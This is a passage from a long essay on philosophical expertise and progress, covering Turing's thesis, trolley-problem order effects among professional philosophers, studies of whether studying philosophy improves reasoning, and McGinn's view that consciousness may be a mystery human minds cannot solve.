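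If there is no such class, philosophy is continuous with science, as metaphilosophical naturalists hold. A naturalist doesn't have to choose between Church and Post. She can say that Turing's thesis is near the centre of the web of belief, where people use it almost as a definition, but that it got there partly because of facts about what human beings can see and remember. She also doesn't have to claim that "Turing machine" means the same as "effective method". In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine described good analysis as replacing a vague expression with a precise one that serves the purposes for which people needed the vague one.

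Penelope Maddy's *Second Philosophy* (2007) develops a version of naturalism that suits this case better than Quine's. Quine justified mathematics mainly by its use in science. Maddy imagines an inquirer who starts with ordinary observation, moves on to scientific methods, and approaches philosophical questions in the same spirit. She judges mathematical methods by how well they serve mathematicians' aims. By that standard, Turing's definition was already a success in 1936 because it helped answer Hilbert and Ackermann's question, even though it had no use in physics at the time.

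### Wittgenstein and Hacker on understanding

Wittgenstein remarked that Turing's machines are "humans who calculate". On this view, Turing reminded readers of something they already knew how to do, and described it clearly enough to remove a confusion, rather than discovering a hidden fact about calculation. Peter Hacker, Wittgenstein's best-known modern interpreter, holds more generally that philosophy contributes to human understanding rather than human knowledge, so philosophers have nothing to discover.

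A follower of Wittgenstein can therefore treat Turing's description of the clerk as clarifying a concept, and his theorems as mathematics. She may also deny that a machine calculates in the same sense as the clerk, because the clerk can cite a rule to justify or correct what she wrote, while a machine merely moves as its construction makes it.

Williamson rejects the idea of a philosophical understanding that falls short of knowledge. If someone doesn't know why something is so, he argues, they don't understand why it is so either. Turing's solution to the decision problem gives a further reason to doubt that the two parts of his paper separate so neatly:

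1. No Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it ever prints a 0.
2. For each machine there is a formula that is provable if and only if the machine prints a 0.
3. So no Turing machine can determine, for every formula, whether it is provable.
4. If a person could do this by an effective method, a Turing machine could do it too.
5. So there is no effective method for doing it.

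Turing proved lines 1 and 2, and line 3 follows from them. Line 4 is his thesis, which rests on the description of the clerk. Without the thesis, he would have shown only that machines of a certain design cannot do the job. Hilbert and Ackermann had expected a method to exist, and they deleted the sentence saying so from the 1938 edition of their book. The philosophical part of Turing's argument helped show them that they had been wrong.

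Hacker's side could reply that line 4 is a rule for using the word "method", so that accepting it is more like adopting a convention than learning a fact. Whether this is right depends on why the clerk has the limits she does. If they come from human eyesight and memory, line 4 is partly a claim about human beings, and the naturalist's reading is better. But they may come from what we are willing to call following a rule. If someone could compare rows of a million nines at a glance, we might say that she was no longer calculating by rule but using some other ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this question without settling it. Turing's remarks support both readings, since he appeals to experience when he discusses the nines but to what is essential to computation when he discusses the shape of the paper.

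### Questions that leave philosophy

Few people now regard the theory of computation as a branch of philosophy, which affects how we should judge philosophy's record. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Kaufman argues that there has been credible disagreement for millennia on every significant philosophical subject, including free will, the nature of truth and whether morality is objective. He thinks this makes it obvious that philosophers will never agree on a "pile of truths", and he sees philosophy as closer to literature than to science.

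A reader replied that this is a selection effect. Philosophers once asked whether matter is made of atoms, what motion is, whether the complexity of living things requires a designer, and whether the universe had a beginning. As people made enormous progress on these questions, the questions mostly moved into other subjects, so anyone who looks only at what philosophers discuss today will miss the successes. The reader added that the rejection of slavery might count as progress in ethics. Someone else answered that philosophers don't deserve the credit for it and that a moral consensus can collapse.

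Another commenter on Kaufman's post, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers accumulate a different kind of result. They may not know which theory of the mind is true, but they know which objections each theory faces and which arguments for it fail. This is progress, though compatible with Kaufman's prediction that philosophers will never agree on the answers.

The selection effect weakens the argument from persistent disagreement, but it doesn't show that philosophers' methods produced the successes. Physicists settled the dispute about atoms with measurements that no ancient philosopher could have made. Turing's case is better evidence for armchair methods, since he needed no laboratory. But this is only one case, and people can also be selective when they choose examples of success.

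Less encouragingly, as solved questions leave philosophy for other subjects, the share of remaining questions that known methods can solve also falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that philosophy begins with 160 questions, half of them solvable by known methods, and that each century people solve half of the solvable questions that remain. In the first century they solve 40 of the 160, or 25%. After three centuries they have solved 70, but a visitor to a philosophy department finds 90 open questions and no answers, and so underestimates what philosophy has achieved. Only ten of the 90 are solvable by known methods. People will solve five of them in the next century, which is less than 6% of the 90, so someone who extrapolates from the early successes will expect far too much.

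The supply of solvable questions can grow, because new methods can make an intractable question tractable, as Turing's did, and an answer can raise new questions. Turing's thesis is about what people can calculate by rule, and it leaves open what machines in general could do. An imaginary machine that performed each step in half the time of the previous step could finish infinitely many steps in a finite time, and so answer questions that no Turing machine can. Whether the laws of nature allow any machine to do more than a Turing machine is partly a question for physicists. Philosophers still argue about whether the human mind can do more, as Gödel suspected.

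## Trolley problems put to professional philosophers

Psychologists can't directly check whether a verdict about right and wrong is correct, but they can test whether people's verdicts stay the same when something that shouldn't matter changes, such as the order of the questions. If philosophical training makes people better at judging cases, such changes should affect philosophers less than other people.

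The best-known experiments use the *trolley problem*. In a case called Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can flip a switch to send it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar, which kills him. Many people accept flipping the switch but not pushing the hiker, although each act kills one person to save five. The orthodox justification for this distinction is the *Doctrine of the Double Effect*, according to which harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. In Push, the hiker's body stops the boxcar, whereas in Switch, flipping the switch would save the five even if the sidetrack were empty.

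### Which case comes first

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman put cases like these to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. The philosophers included 91 people with a PhD in philosophy who reported specialising or being competent in ethics. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table gives the share who rated Push and Switch the same.

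| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Order mattered in every group, and the differences between groups were well within what chance would produce. People who see Push first tend to condemn it and then rate Switch as similarly bad. People who see Switch first tend to accept it but don't then accept Push. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) describe the same asymmetry, in which people's verdicts shift only on actions they normally accept, and only after they have considered one they don't.

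Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used cases of moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl. Other cases contrasted acting with failing to act, such as snatching a drowning man's life vest or not offering him one. The order effects were again about as large for philosophers as for everyone else.

At the end, participants said whether using one person's death as a means to saving several is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel's (2012) *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases favored the same answer, the figures were 70% and 28%. For philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics, they were 62%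 and 29%. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophical skill with such cases consists less in applying stable principles than in finding principles afterwards to justify verdicts that have other causes.

### A second experiment with more safeguards

The philosophers may have answered carelessly or had no settled views. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to give expertise a better chance to show an effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics.

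Half the participants rated Switch and Push, and the other half rated Switch and Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person in front of the boxcar. Half the participants also had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

Switch received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers are worse. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium effect. Ratings of the other cases changed less, by 0.31 standard deviations for Drop and 0.18 for Push. The share of people who rated Push and Switch the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. The share who rated Drop and Switch the same was 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first.

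Instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took to answer, from a median of 49 seconds to 98 on the first case, but did not detectably reduce the effect of order. Philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem, were experts on it or already had a stable opinion about it were no steadier than other philosophers. The share who rated the two cases the same rose from 26% with Switch first to 56% with Switch second among ethics specialists, and from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. This difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.06) and was one of many the researchers examined, so it is weak evidence that specialists are more affected by order.

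The results also don't rule out an advantage for philosophers. In one analysis of these ratings, order affected philosophers slightly less than other academics, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.08). The study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.23. Because the researchers coded each factor as +1 or −1, this corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3 (1.23⁴) between the two groups' order effects. The study could therefore reliably detect an advantage only if order changed the odds of an answer more than twice as much in one group as in the other.

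The effect on the Doctrine of the Double Effect did not recur, with 59% of philosophers endorsing it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Switch second. However, only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a fair replication. There is therefore much better evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts than that it changes their principles.

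### Saving 200 or letting 600 die

The 2015 participants also read about a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants instead read descriptions of the same programmes that gave the number of people who would die. A second problem, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure.

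The two programmes save the same number of people on average, however they are worded. Yet 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording described deaths, and 32% did when it described people saved. For other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Since the researchers assigned the wording at random, at least about 47% of these philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other version. Philosophers who called themselves experts on such effects did no better. Other kinds of experience may not help either, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to this effect than college students.

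The psychologist David Mandel suggests that changing one's answer when the wording changes may be rational. If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 will die" as "at least 600", the certain option is better under the "saved" wording than under the "die" wording. But then each wording should produce the same answers whether people read it first or second. Instead, people's answers to the second problem moved towards those typical of the wording they had read first.

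### Does order matter outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Regina Rini found the 2012 results puzzling because experts shouldn't need to react afresh to a familiar case. Peter Singer, for example, has written about global poverty for over forty years. If someone asks him whether people who would save a drowning child must also help the distant poor, he will repeat his view. Rini suggests that the philosophers whose judgments shifted may have had no settled verdict, which does no harm unless they build theories on those judgments. The 2015 questions about stable opinions addressed this possibility, and the judgments of people who said their opinions were stable shifted too. Rini replies that professionals may be reluctant to call their own opinions unstable, so the questions may not have identified the people whose opinions really were stable.

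Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood suggest that people may have learned something from the first case that rightly affected their view of the second. They add that order affects perception too, and nobody stops relying on perception for that reason. Schwitzgebel agrees that the size and frequency of the effects are what matter, but he doubts that specialists learned anything new about the trolley problem from a short questionnaire.

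The order of cases may also have influenced published philosophy. Judith Jarvis Thomson described a version of Switch in which the sidetrack loops back towards the five, so that the boxcar would still kill them if it did not hit the one person first. Moral philosophers widely accept turning the boxcar in such cases. Commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, Mike Otsuka wondered whether they would have accepted it if they had first met a looping case alongside a case like Push. He once presented cases in that order to a class of undergraduates, and most of those who offered an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in the looping case. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no strong relation between an author's conclusions and the order of the author's cases.

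### "You" or "Jim"

Philosophers sometimes differ from other people, but not in ways that support the claim that they have expertise. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used Bernard Williams's story about a botanist who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the others if the botanist shoots one. Some participants read that the botanist was "you", and others read that he was Jim. All then said whether the botanist was morally obliged to shoot. A second experiment used a version of Switch and asked whether flipping the switch was permissible. The table shows how many answered yes.

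| | "You" | "Jim" or "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Obliged to shoot: undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Obliged to shoot: philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to flip the switch: undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| Permissible to flip the switch: philosophers | 89% | 64% |

The undergraduates were more demanding and more permissive towards a stranger than towards themselves, while the reverse was true of the philosophers. The samples were small, with 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers in the first experiment and 49 philosophers in the second, so a few unusual answers could matter a good deal. Differences in recruitment could also matter, because the undergraduate figures for the switch come from an earlier study.

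Tobia and colleagues consider the reply that philosophers trust their own motives more than Jim's, which would be a morally relevant difference. They answer that anyone who makes this reply would have to show both that philosophers believe this about themselves and that it is true. They concede that their results don't challenge the claim that only ethicists are experts on moral cases.

In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) measured expertise by testing knowledge of the free will debate rather than by job title. Extraversion still predicted judgements about freedom and responsibility among people who did well on the test. This suggests that knowing the arguments doesn't remove the influence of temperament, but because the result is a correlation rather than an experimental effect, it doesn't show that anyone's verdict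 is unstable.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found more mixed results when they tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected ethicists too, but ethicists sometimes had a slight advantage. In their post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they raise the possibility that appeals to expertise had only delayed a challenge to armchair philosophers.

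Another experiment, described in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, suggests that a skill can improve without producing better verdicts. It compared philosophers with psychology undergraduates on the automatic inferences people make from words, such as inferring from "she sees his point" that something is in front of her eyes. Philosophers were better at suppressing inferences that did not fit the context, but they were no less prone to the related bias that this skill seemed most likely to prevent.

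Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting philosophers in July 2026 for a new study of their intuitions about thought experiments, according to Bauer (2026, *Survey*).

### Who has to prove what

Philosophers began appealing to their own expertise after surveys found that irrelevant factors influenced ordinary people's verdicts on cases. According to this *expertise defence*, results about undergraduates are no reason to distrust professionals. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues replied in 2010 that the defence needs evidence that philosophers' verdicts are better than other people's, not just different. Years of practice do not always produce expertise, and expertise in one task often doesn't help with another, so a philosopher who is excellent at logic may judge cases no better than anyone else.

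Williamson replied in 2011 that the burden of proof is on critics who want philosophers to abandon an established method. Training in most disciplines makes people better at the discipline's work, so the critics should show that philosophy is an exception. He also thinks they misidentify the skill. A trained philosopher reads a case carefully, notices which details matter and works out what follows from a verdict, and she doesn't need a special instinct for reaching verdicts to do this.

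Experiments since then have partly provided the evidence against expertise that Williamson demanded, at least for a few moral cases. If training made people careful about which details matter, it should have helped them ignore the difference between "200 will be saved" and "600 will die", especially when they were told to consider other descriptions. But participants did not have to invent a counterexample, find the faulty step in an argument, trace the consequences of a theory or answer a critic. They worked alone and usually spent a minute or two on a case that a philosopher might discuss with colleagues for months. The trolley and disease problems also did not test verdicts about knowledge, such as the one on the stopped clock.

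Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022), in *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, distinguish "immune" experts from "informed" ones. Irrelevant factors don't influence an immune expert. An informed expert might be as vulnerable to them as anyone else but still judge better overall because she has relevant knowledge. The abstract of *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* likewise claims only a partial vindication of the expertise defence. This more modest view fits the results better, but it is harder to test because of Cummins's problem of how to calibrate intuitions.

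*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training and experience contribute to it. But people often feel that practice has improved them, and that feeling is a poor guide to whether it has.

### When practice produces good intuitions

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who quickly made good decisions, and Kahneman had studied confident people who made predictable mistakes. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for noticeable cues to predict what will happen. The expert must also have had a good chance to learn those regularities through long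 practice with prompt and clear feedback.

Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, and a player who overlooks a threat usually loses a piece within a few moves. Weather is less regular than chess, but a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow knows by tomorrow night whether it rained. After a few hundred such forecasts, she can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days and adjust. Studies in the 1970s found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained.

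In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as which patients would recover or which prisoners would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. A therapist can see at once whether a remark has upset a patient, but she may never learn whether that patient relapsed five years after leaving. Kahneman and Klein therefore expect professionals to be skilled in some parts of their job and not in others, often without knowing which.

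Whether the first condition holds in philosophy is itself a philosophical question. A moral realist may think that wrongness depends on the features of acts as regularly as pressure depends on temperature, while a sceptic may think there is nothing to learn. But even if the realist is right, someone who never finds out which of her verdicts were correct can't learn much from them. Long-range political forecasters can at least check their predictions decades later, but a philosopher who judges that it is wrong to push the hiker will probably never find out whether she was right.

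### Thirty-seven graded answers

Some arithmetic shows how much feedback it would take just to recognise a good judge. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and we want to tell her apart from a person who guesses and is right half the time. We are willing to mistake a guesser for a good judge 5% of the time, and we want an 80% chance of recognising the good judge. With the usual normal approximation, the number of independent questions needed is:

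n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 36.5

We need about 37 questions with known answers. Someone who predicts every day whether it will rain gets that many in just over five weeks. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, we need about 153.

A moral philosopher may judge hundreds of cases over a career, but almost none of them can be used to measure how good her judgement is. Good and bad judges alike get the easy cases right, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, because everyone agrees about them. Better judgement would show on the hard cases, but those have no answer that all parties accept. As a result, neither the philosopher nor the people who train her can tell whether she is improving.

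### The feedback philosophers do get

Some feedback in philosophy is quick and decisive. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that a principle in Frege's logical system led to what is now called Russell's paradox. Frege had worked on the system for decades, but he accepted within days that something was badly wrong. Philosophers often learn in a similar, less dramatic way that two of their beliefs conflict or that a premise doesn't support a conclusion. Proofs also show them which combinations of principles are inconsistent.

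People learn from this feedback how to find inconsistencies, but not which belief to give up. In the trolley experiments, a philosopher can rate Push and Switch the same and reject the Doctrine of the Double Effect, or rate them differently and accept it. Both combinations are consistent, and the order of the cases seems to have influenced which one some people chose. Schwitzgebel suspects that the wish to be consistent is part of the cause. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker feels some pressure to condemn flipping the switch, and philosophers might feel more of it because they care more than most people about consistency.

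Objections from colleagues give a philosopher broader feedback. A colleague may notice a detail she missed or describe a similar case that prompts a different verdict. But colleagues often share her training and may have learned the same cases in the same order, so their agreement may add little support to her verdicts.

These differences would explain why philosophers can be good at evaluating arguments, as some studies of philosophy graduate students suggest, without being noticeably better at judging cases. The explanation fits the results, but none of the experiments tested it by varying how much feedback people got. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training based on feedback might reduce bias where reflection did not. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post proposed showing philosophers how the order of the cases tends to change people's verdicts, then letting them reconsider their own.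 Schwitzgebel answered that this might reduce the effect, or might make it worse by strengthening the wish to be consistent. He added that even if the verdicts became stable, they might still be wrong.

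## Philosophy students compared with other students

If philosophers use the same mental abilities as everyone else, people who reason well in general should tend to do well at philosophy, and practicing philosophy should make them somewhat better at other kinds of thinking. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly by testing philosophy students on other subjects.

### A hundred machines

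If five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes and all 100 work at the same time. Many people immediately think of 100 minutes.

Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to measure how readily people check their first thought. Each question suggests a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In *Philosophical Temperament*, Livengood, Sytsma and colleagues (2010) studied more than 4,000 people and found that philosophers tended to be more reflective than others with the same level of education. Their data couldn't show whether philosophy teaches people to reflect or attracts people who already do, and they suggested following the same people over several years.

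There is evidence that philosophy attracts students who already reason well. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, tested students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course and found that they already scored far above the population average. A week of philosophy can hardly have produced that gap, though some of it may reflect a general difference between university students and the rest of the population.

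In *Great Minds do not Think Alike*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd (2023) reports two studies of 1,299 philosophers and laypeople. Participants with higher reflection scores were more likely to prefer atheism to theism, and to accept harming one person to save others in a trolley problem. Most of the links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared when Byrd controlled for other differences, such as skill with numbers and a preference for open-minded thinking. In *New Talk*, he reports that one of the studies also confirmed that people with a PhD in philosophy are more reflective.

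Even if reflection were still linked to philosophical views after every adjustment, that would not show that reflective people answer philosophical questions better. Anyone can check the answer to the widget problem with arithmetic, but there is no such check for atheism. Philosophers are also a reflective group, yet the order in which they saw trolley problems affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's.

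### American undergraduates

The best way to separate the effect of studying philosophy from differences in who chooses to study it would be to assign students to the subject at random. Few students would agree to that, so Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used surveys that American students had completed at the beginning and end of their degrees. The sample was 649,511 students at 804 colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors.

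New students reported their scores on the SAT, a test for university applicants. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported any scores on the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and the LSAT, a law school test that is mainly logic. Later students instead answered questions about their habits of mind, such as curiosity and rigour, and their openness to other views ("pluralistic orientation").

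Students who majored in philosophy already differed considerably from other students when they started university. A student whose SAT Verbal score was one standard deviation higher had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. The corresponding figures were 34% for habits of mind and 13% for pluralistic orientation, while SAT Math scores made no detectable difference. To account for these initial differences when comparing students at the end of their degrees, Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted GRE and LSAT results for SAT scores, and later answers for first-year answers to the same questions.

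| Measure | Philosophy majors' adjusted advantage | In standard deviations | Philosophy's rank among majors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 33 points (573 against 540) | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 2 points (157 against 155) | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | None detected | – | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of mind | – | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic orientation | – | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

If 33 points is 0.48 standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 69 points, presumably measured among students with similar SAT scores. Scores would vary more among all GRE candidates, so the same 33 points would be a smaller fraction of a standard deviation.

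Because the SAT measures ability imperfectly, adjusting for SAT scores leaves some selection uncorrected, but probably not much here. Suppose studying philosophy has no effect, and future philosophy majors start *D* standard deviations ahead in verbal ability. If a share *r* of the variation in SAT scores within each group reflects ability and the rest is luck, the adjustment removes *rD* and leaves a false advantage of (1 − *r*)*D*. The 57% figure implies a starting lead of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. If a tenth of the variation is luck, the false advantage is only about 0.045 standard deviations, far too small to explain the GRE Verbal result.

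Differences that the SAT doesn't measure are more worrying. Prinzing and Vazquez point out that it has no section on logical reasoning, so philosophy majors may already have been better at logic before college. Two students with the same scores at eighteen may also be improving at different rates. For example, a student who chooses philosophy might have kept reading difficult books whatever her major.

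Only some students take the GRE or LSAT, so the results would be misleading if only the best philosophy students took them but both strong and average students in other subjects did. In that case, a high SAT score should raise the odds of taking the GRE or LSAT more for philosophy majors than for others. Prinzing and Vazquez found no such difference.

The self-reports are weaker evidence. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* lists a question about how often in the past year students supported their opinions with a logical argument. Philosophy teachers set this as homework, so a student could truthfully answer "frequently" without forming a habit that outlasts the course. In *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, a version for general readers, Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) add that their measures do not show whether graduates use their abilities for truth and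 justice or for personal gain. The American Philosophical Association, which advertises philosophy students' high test scores, funded the research.

Studying philosophy probably improves people's scores on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, though by an uncertain amount. The improvement seems fairly specific, because philosophy students have no advantage on the GRE Quantitative section, where a general improvement in reasoning should also have raised their scores. They spend years reading dense prose and looking for gaps in arguments, which is close to what the LSAT and the GRE Verbal section require.

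### Two trials in English primary schools

Researchers can use random allocation with children, because a school can add a weekly philosophy lesson without changing anyone's career. In Philosophy for Children, a programme that began in the United States around 1970, pupils sit in a circle and think up questions about a story, picture or film. They vote for one question and discuss it, giving reasons for what they say. One group discussed whether a healthy heart should go to someone who has not looked after themselves.

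The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that pays for trials of teaching methods, funded two trials of the programme. For the first, described in *Philosophy for Children* (2015), Gorard, Siddiqui and See randomly chose 22 of 48 primary schools to start the programme in early 2013, while the other 26 waited. They followed pupils in Years 4 and 5, aged about eight to ten. Most schools held one session a week, usually in place of a literacy lesson.

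The main outcome was the progress of 1,529 pupils between two sets of national tests. The effect was 0.12 standard deviations in reading, 0.10 in maths and 0.03 in writing. For pupils eligible for free school meals, a common sign of poverty, the effects were 0.29, 0.20 and 0.17. On a separate reasoning test, the effect for all pupils was 0.07. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Philosophy for Children* describes the overall reading and maths results as about two months of additional progress.

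These results were less secure than they sounded. In Camden's *EEF defends philosophy report*, a news article, the maths teacher Andrew Old complained that the researchers had not tested whether chance could explain them. Gorard and colleagues thought chance an unlikely explanation, but some rough arithmetic suggests otherwise. They allocated whole schools, and pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another, so 1,529 pupils provide less information than the number suggests. When planning the trial, they assumed that a fifth of the variation in scores was between schools. With about 32 pupils per school, the sample is then worth

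1,529 / (1 + 31 × 0.2) ≈ 212

independent pupils. The standard error of the effect is about 2/√212, or 0.14, which is larger than the reading effect itself. For progress, the share of variation between schools may be smaller. But even if it is only a twentieth, the standard error is about 0.08, and the reading effect is one and a half standard errors from zero, when researchers usually look for about two.

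A reader of Camden's article mentioned another problem, *regression to the mean*. A group that does badly on one test has usually been a little unlucky, so it tends to do better on the next. The philosophy schools began 0.16 standard deviations behind the others in reading and finished 0.04 behind. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between pupils' earlier and later reading scores. If differences between the groups behave like differences between pupils, the gap should have shrunk to about 0.10 without any philosophy, which would account for half of the apparent benefit.

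In the second trial, reported in *Evaluation of philosophy for children*, Lord, Dirie and colleagues (2021) compared 75 schools that used the programme with 123 that did not. They found no evidence of an effect on reading or maths, either for all pupils or for disadvantaged ones. The Education Endowment Foundation gave this result a security rating of five out of five, compared with three for the first trial. For the main outcome, disadvantaged pupils' reading, it reported no additional progress on average. This doesn't exclude a tiny benefit, since the foundation had also counted the first trial's effect of 0.03 on writing as zero months of additional progress.

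Poor delivery may explain some of the difference. After two years, 35 of the 75 schools were not running the programme at the expected level, and six were not running it at all. But eight of the 22 schools in the first trial had also fallen short, and the trainers' ratings of each school's delivery barely correlated with its pupils' progress. The foundation now says that the first trial tested the programme under the best possible conditions, although the original report described it as a test of whether the programme could work at scale. The most likely explanation is that chance and regression to the mean made a small or non-existent effect look larger in the first trial.

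Earlier results fit this explanation. Gorard and colleagues describe a study in Dundee that had complete data for only 115 pupils and found an effect size of 0.7 on an earlier version of the reasoning test. The effect in the 48-school trial was a tenth as large. Small studies often find larger effects than big ones, partly because researchers are more likely to publish a small study if its result is striking.

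Neither trial tested whether the children became better at philosophy. In the second, 93% of teachers using the programme thought pupils had become better at expressing their views clearly, but the pupils' survey answers showed no improvement in their social and communication skills.

### What a correlation leaves open

The carry-over claim is that improving general reasoning improves philosophy. Studies of philosophy students mostly test the reverse, whether practice in philosophy improves general reasoning, and one can be true without the other. A better memory would help a chess player, for example, but playing chess might do little for her memory of anything else. So neither the disappointing results in English schools nor the better results for American undergraduates are good evidence about whether the carry-over claim is true.

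Correlations between abilities are also easy to overinterpret. If two scores have a correlation of 0.6, each can predict 36% of the variation in the other, a proportion called the *shared variance* and found by squaring the correlation. A high shared variance would fit the same-capacity claim, but good schooling, good health or a habit of concentrating could also raise two separate abilities together. Schoolchildren who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at grammar too, yet the brain-damaged men Varley studied could still calculate after losing much of their grammar. The same caution applies when AI systems' scores on different tests rise together.

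Among professional philosophers, general reasoning ability could correlate only weakly with the quality of philosophical work even if philosophical skill is ordinary reasoning. These philosophers have been selected over many years for verbal and logical ability. If they differ little in general reasoning, those differences can't explain much of the variation in their work, just as height explains less about success among professional basketball players than among the general public.

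Researchers have no accepted measure of how good someone's answers to philosophical questions are. Students with better general reasoning may well get higher exam marks, but examiners give those marks for clarity, knowledge of the literature and quality of argument. They can give top marks both to a student who argues that a promise made to a robber is binding and to one who argues that it is not, although at least one of them is wrong.

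## Consciousness as a problem human minds may be unable to solve

Philosophers could reason perfectly well and still never settle a question, if the answer required a concept that humans cannot form. Colin McGinn thinks consciousness raises such a question. Someone who looks at a living brain sees grey tissue, while its owner may be tasting coffee or remembering a tune. Changes in the tissue change the experience, so the experience evidently depends on the brain, but nobody has explained how, and McGinn takes this to be the mind-body problem.

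### Problems and mysteries

McGinn starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *problems*, which human minds are in principle equipped to answer, and *mysteries*, which they are not. McGinn (1994) sets out Chomsky's reasoning in *The Problem of Philosophy*. Children learn the grammar of their language with little effort, although it is objectively as complicated as advanced physics. Chomsky infers that they are born prepared for languages with a certain structure, which would make languages with other structures hard for them to learn. He thinks the ability to invent theories may be similar, so whatever helps people find the right theory in one subject may prevent them from finding it in another. His own candidate for a mystery is the free use of language. Linguists can describe the grammar that a speaker knows, but they have made little progress in explaining why she says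 what she does.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn applies the idea of cognitive closure to properties. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, so they are closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons still exist, so a property can be entirely natural even if some kinds of mind cannot grasp it.

### The argument of 1989

McGinn's argument can be laid out as follows, with *P* for the property that would explain consciousness:

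1. Some natural property of the brain, *P*, explains how the brain produces consciousness.
2. People could reach the concept of *P* only by studying consciousness directly or by studying the brain.
3. Introspection shows people their conscious states, but not *P*.
4. Perception shows people the brain, but not *P*.
5. No inference from what people perceive in the brain will introduce the concept of *P*.
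6. So human minds are cognitively closed to *P*.

McGinn supports line 1 by comparing consciousness with life. Life came from lifeless matter, and we assume that something about how the matter was organised explains this, even if no one ever finds out what. Treating the link between brain and experience as a brute fact seems to him too much like accepting a miracle.

Line 3 is about introspection. Someone who attends to a pain learns what it is like, but no amount of attention will show her how it depends on nerve cells. McGinn adds an argument about bats, which find their way by echoes. He thinks people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have, so a man born blind can't grasp what it is like to see red, and nobody can grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. A general theory of consciousness would explain how the bat's brain produces the bat's experience, and people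 couldn't understand that explanation without grasping the experience. If he is right, a general theory is beyond us, although this argument alone doesn't rule out a theory of human consciousness.

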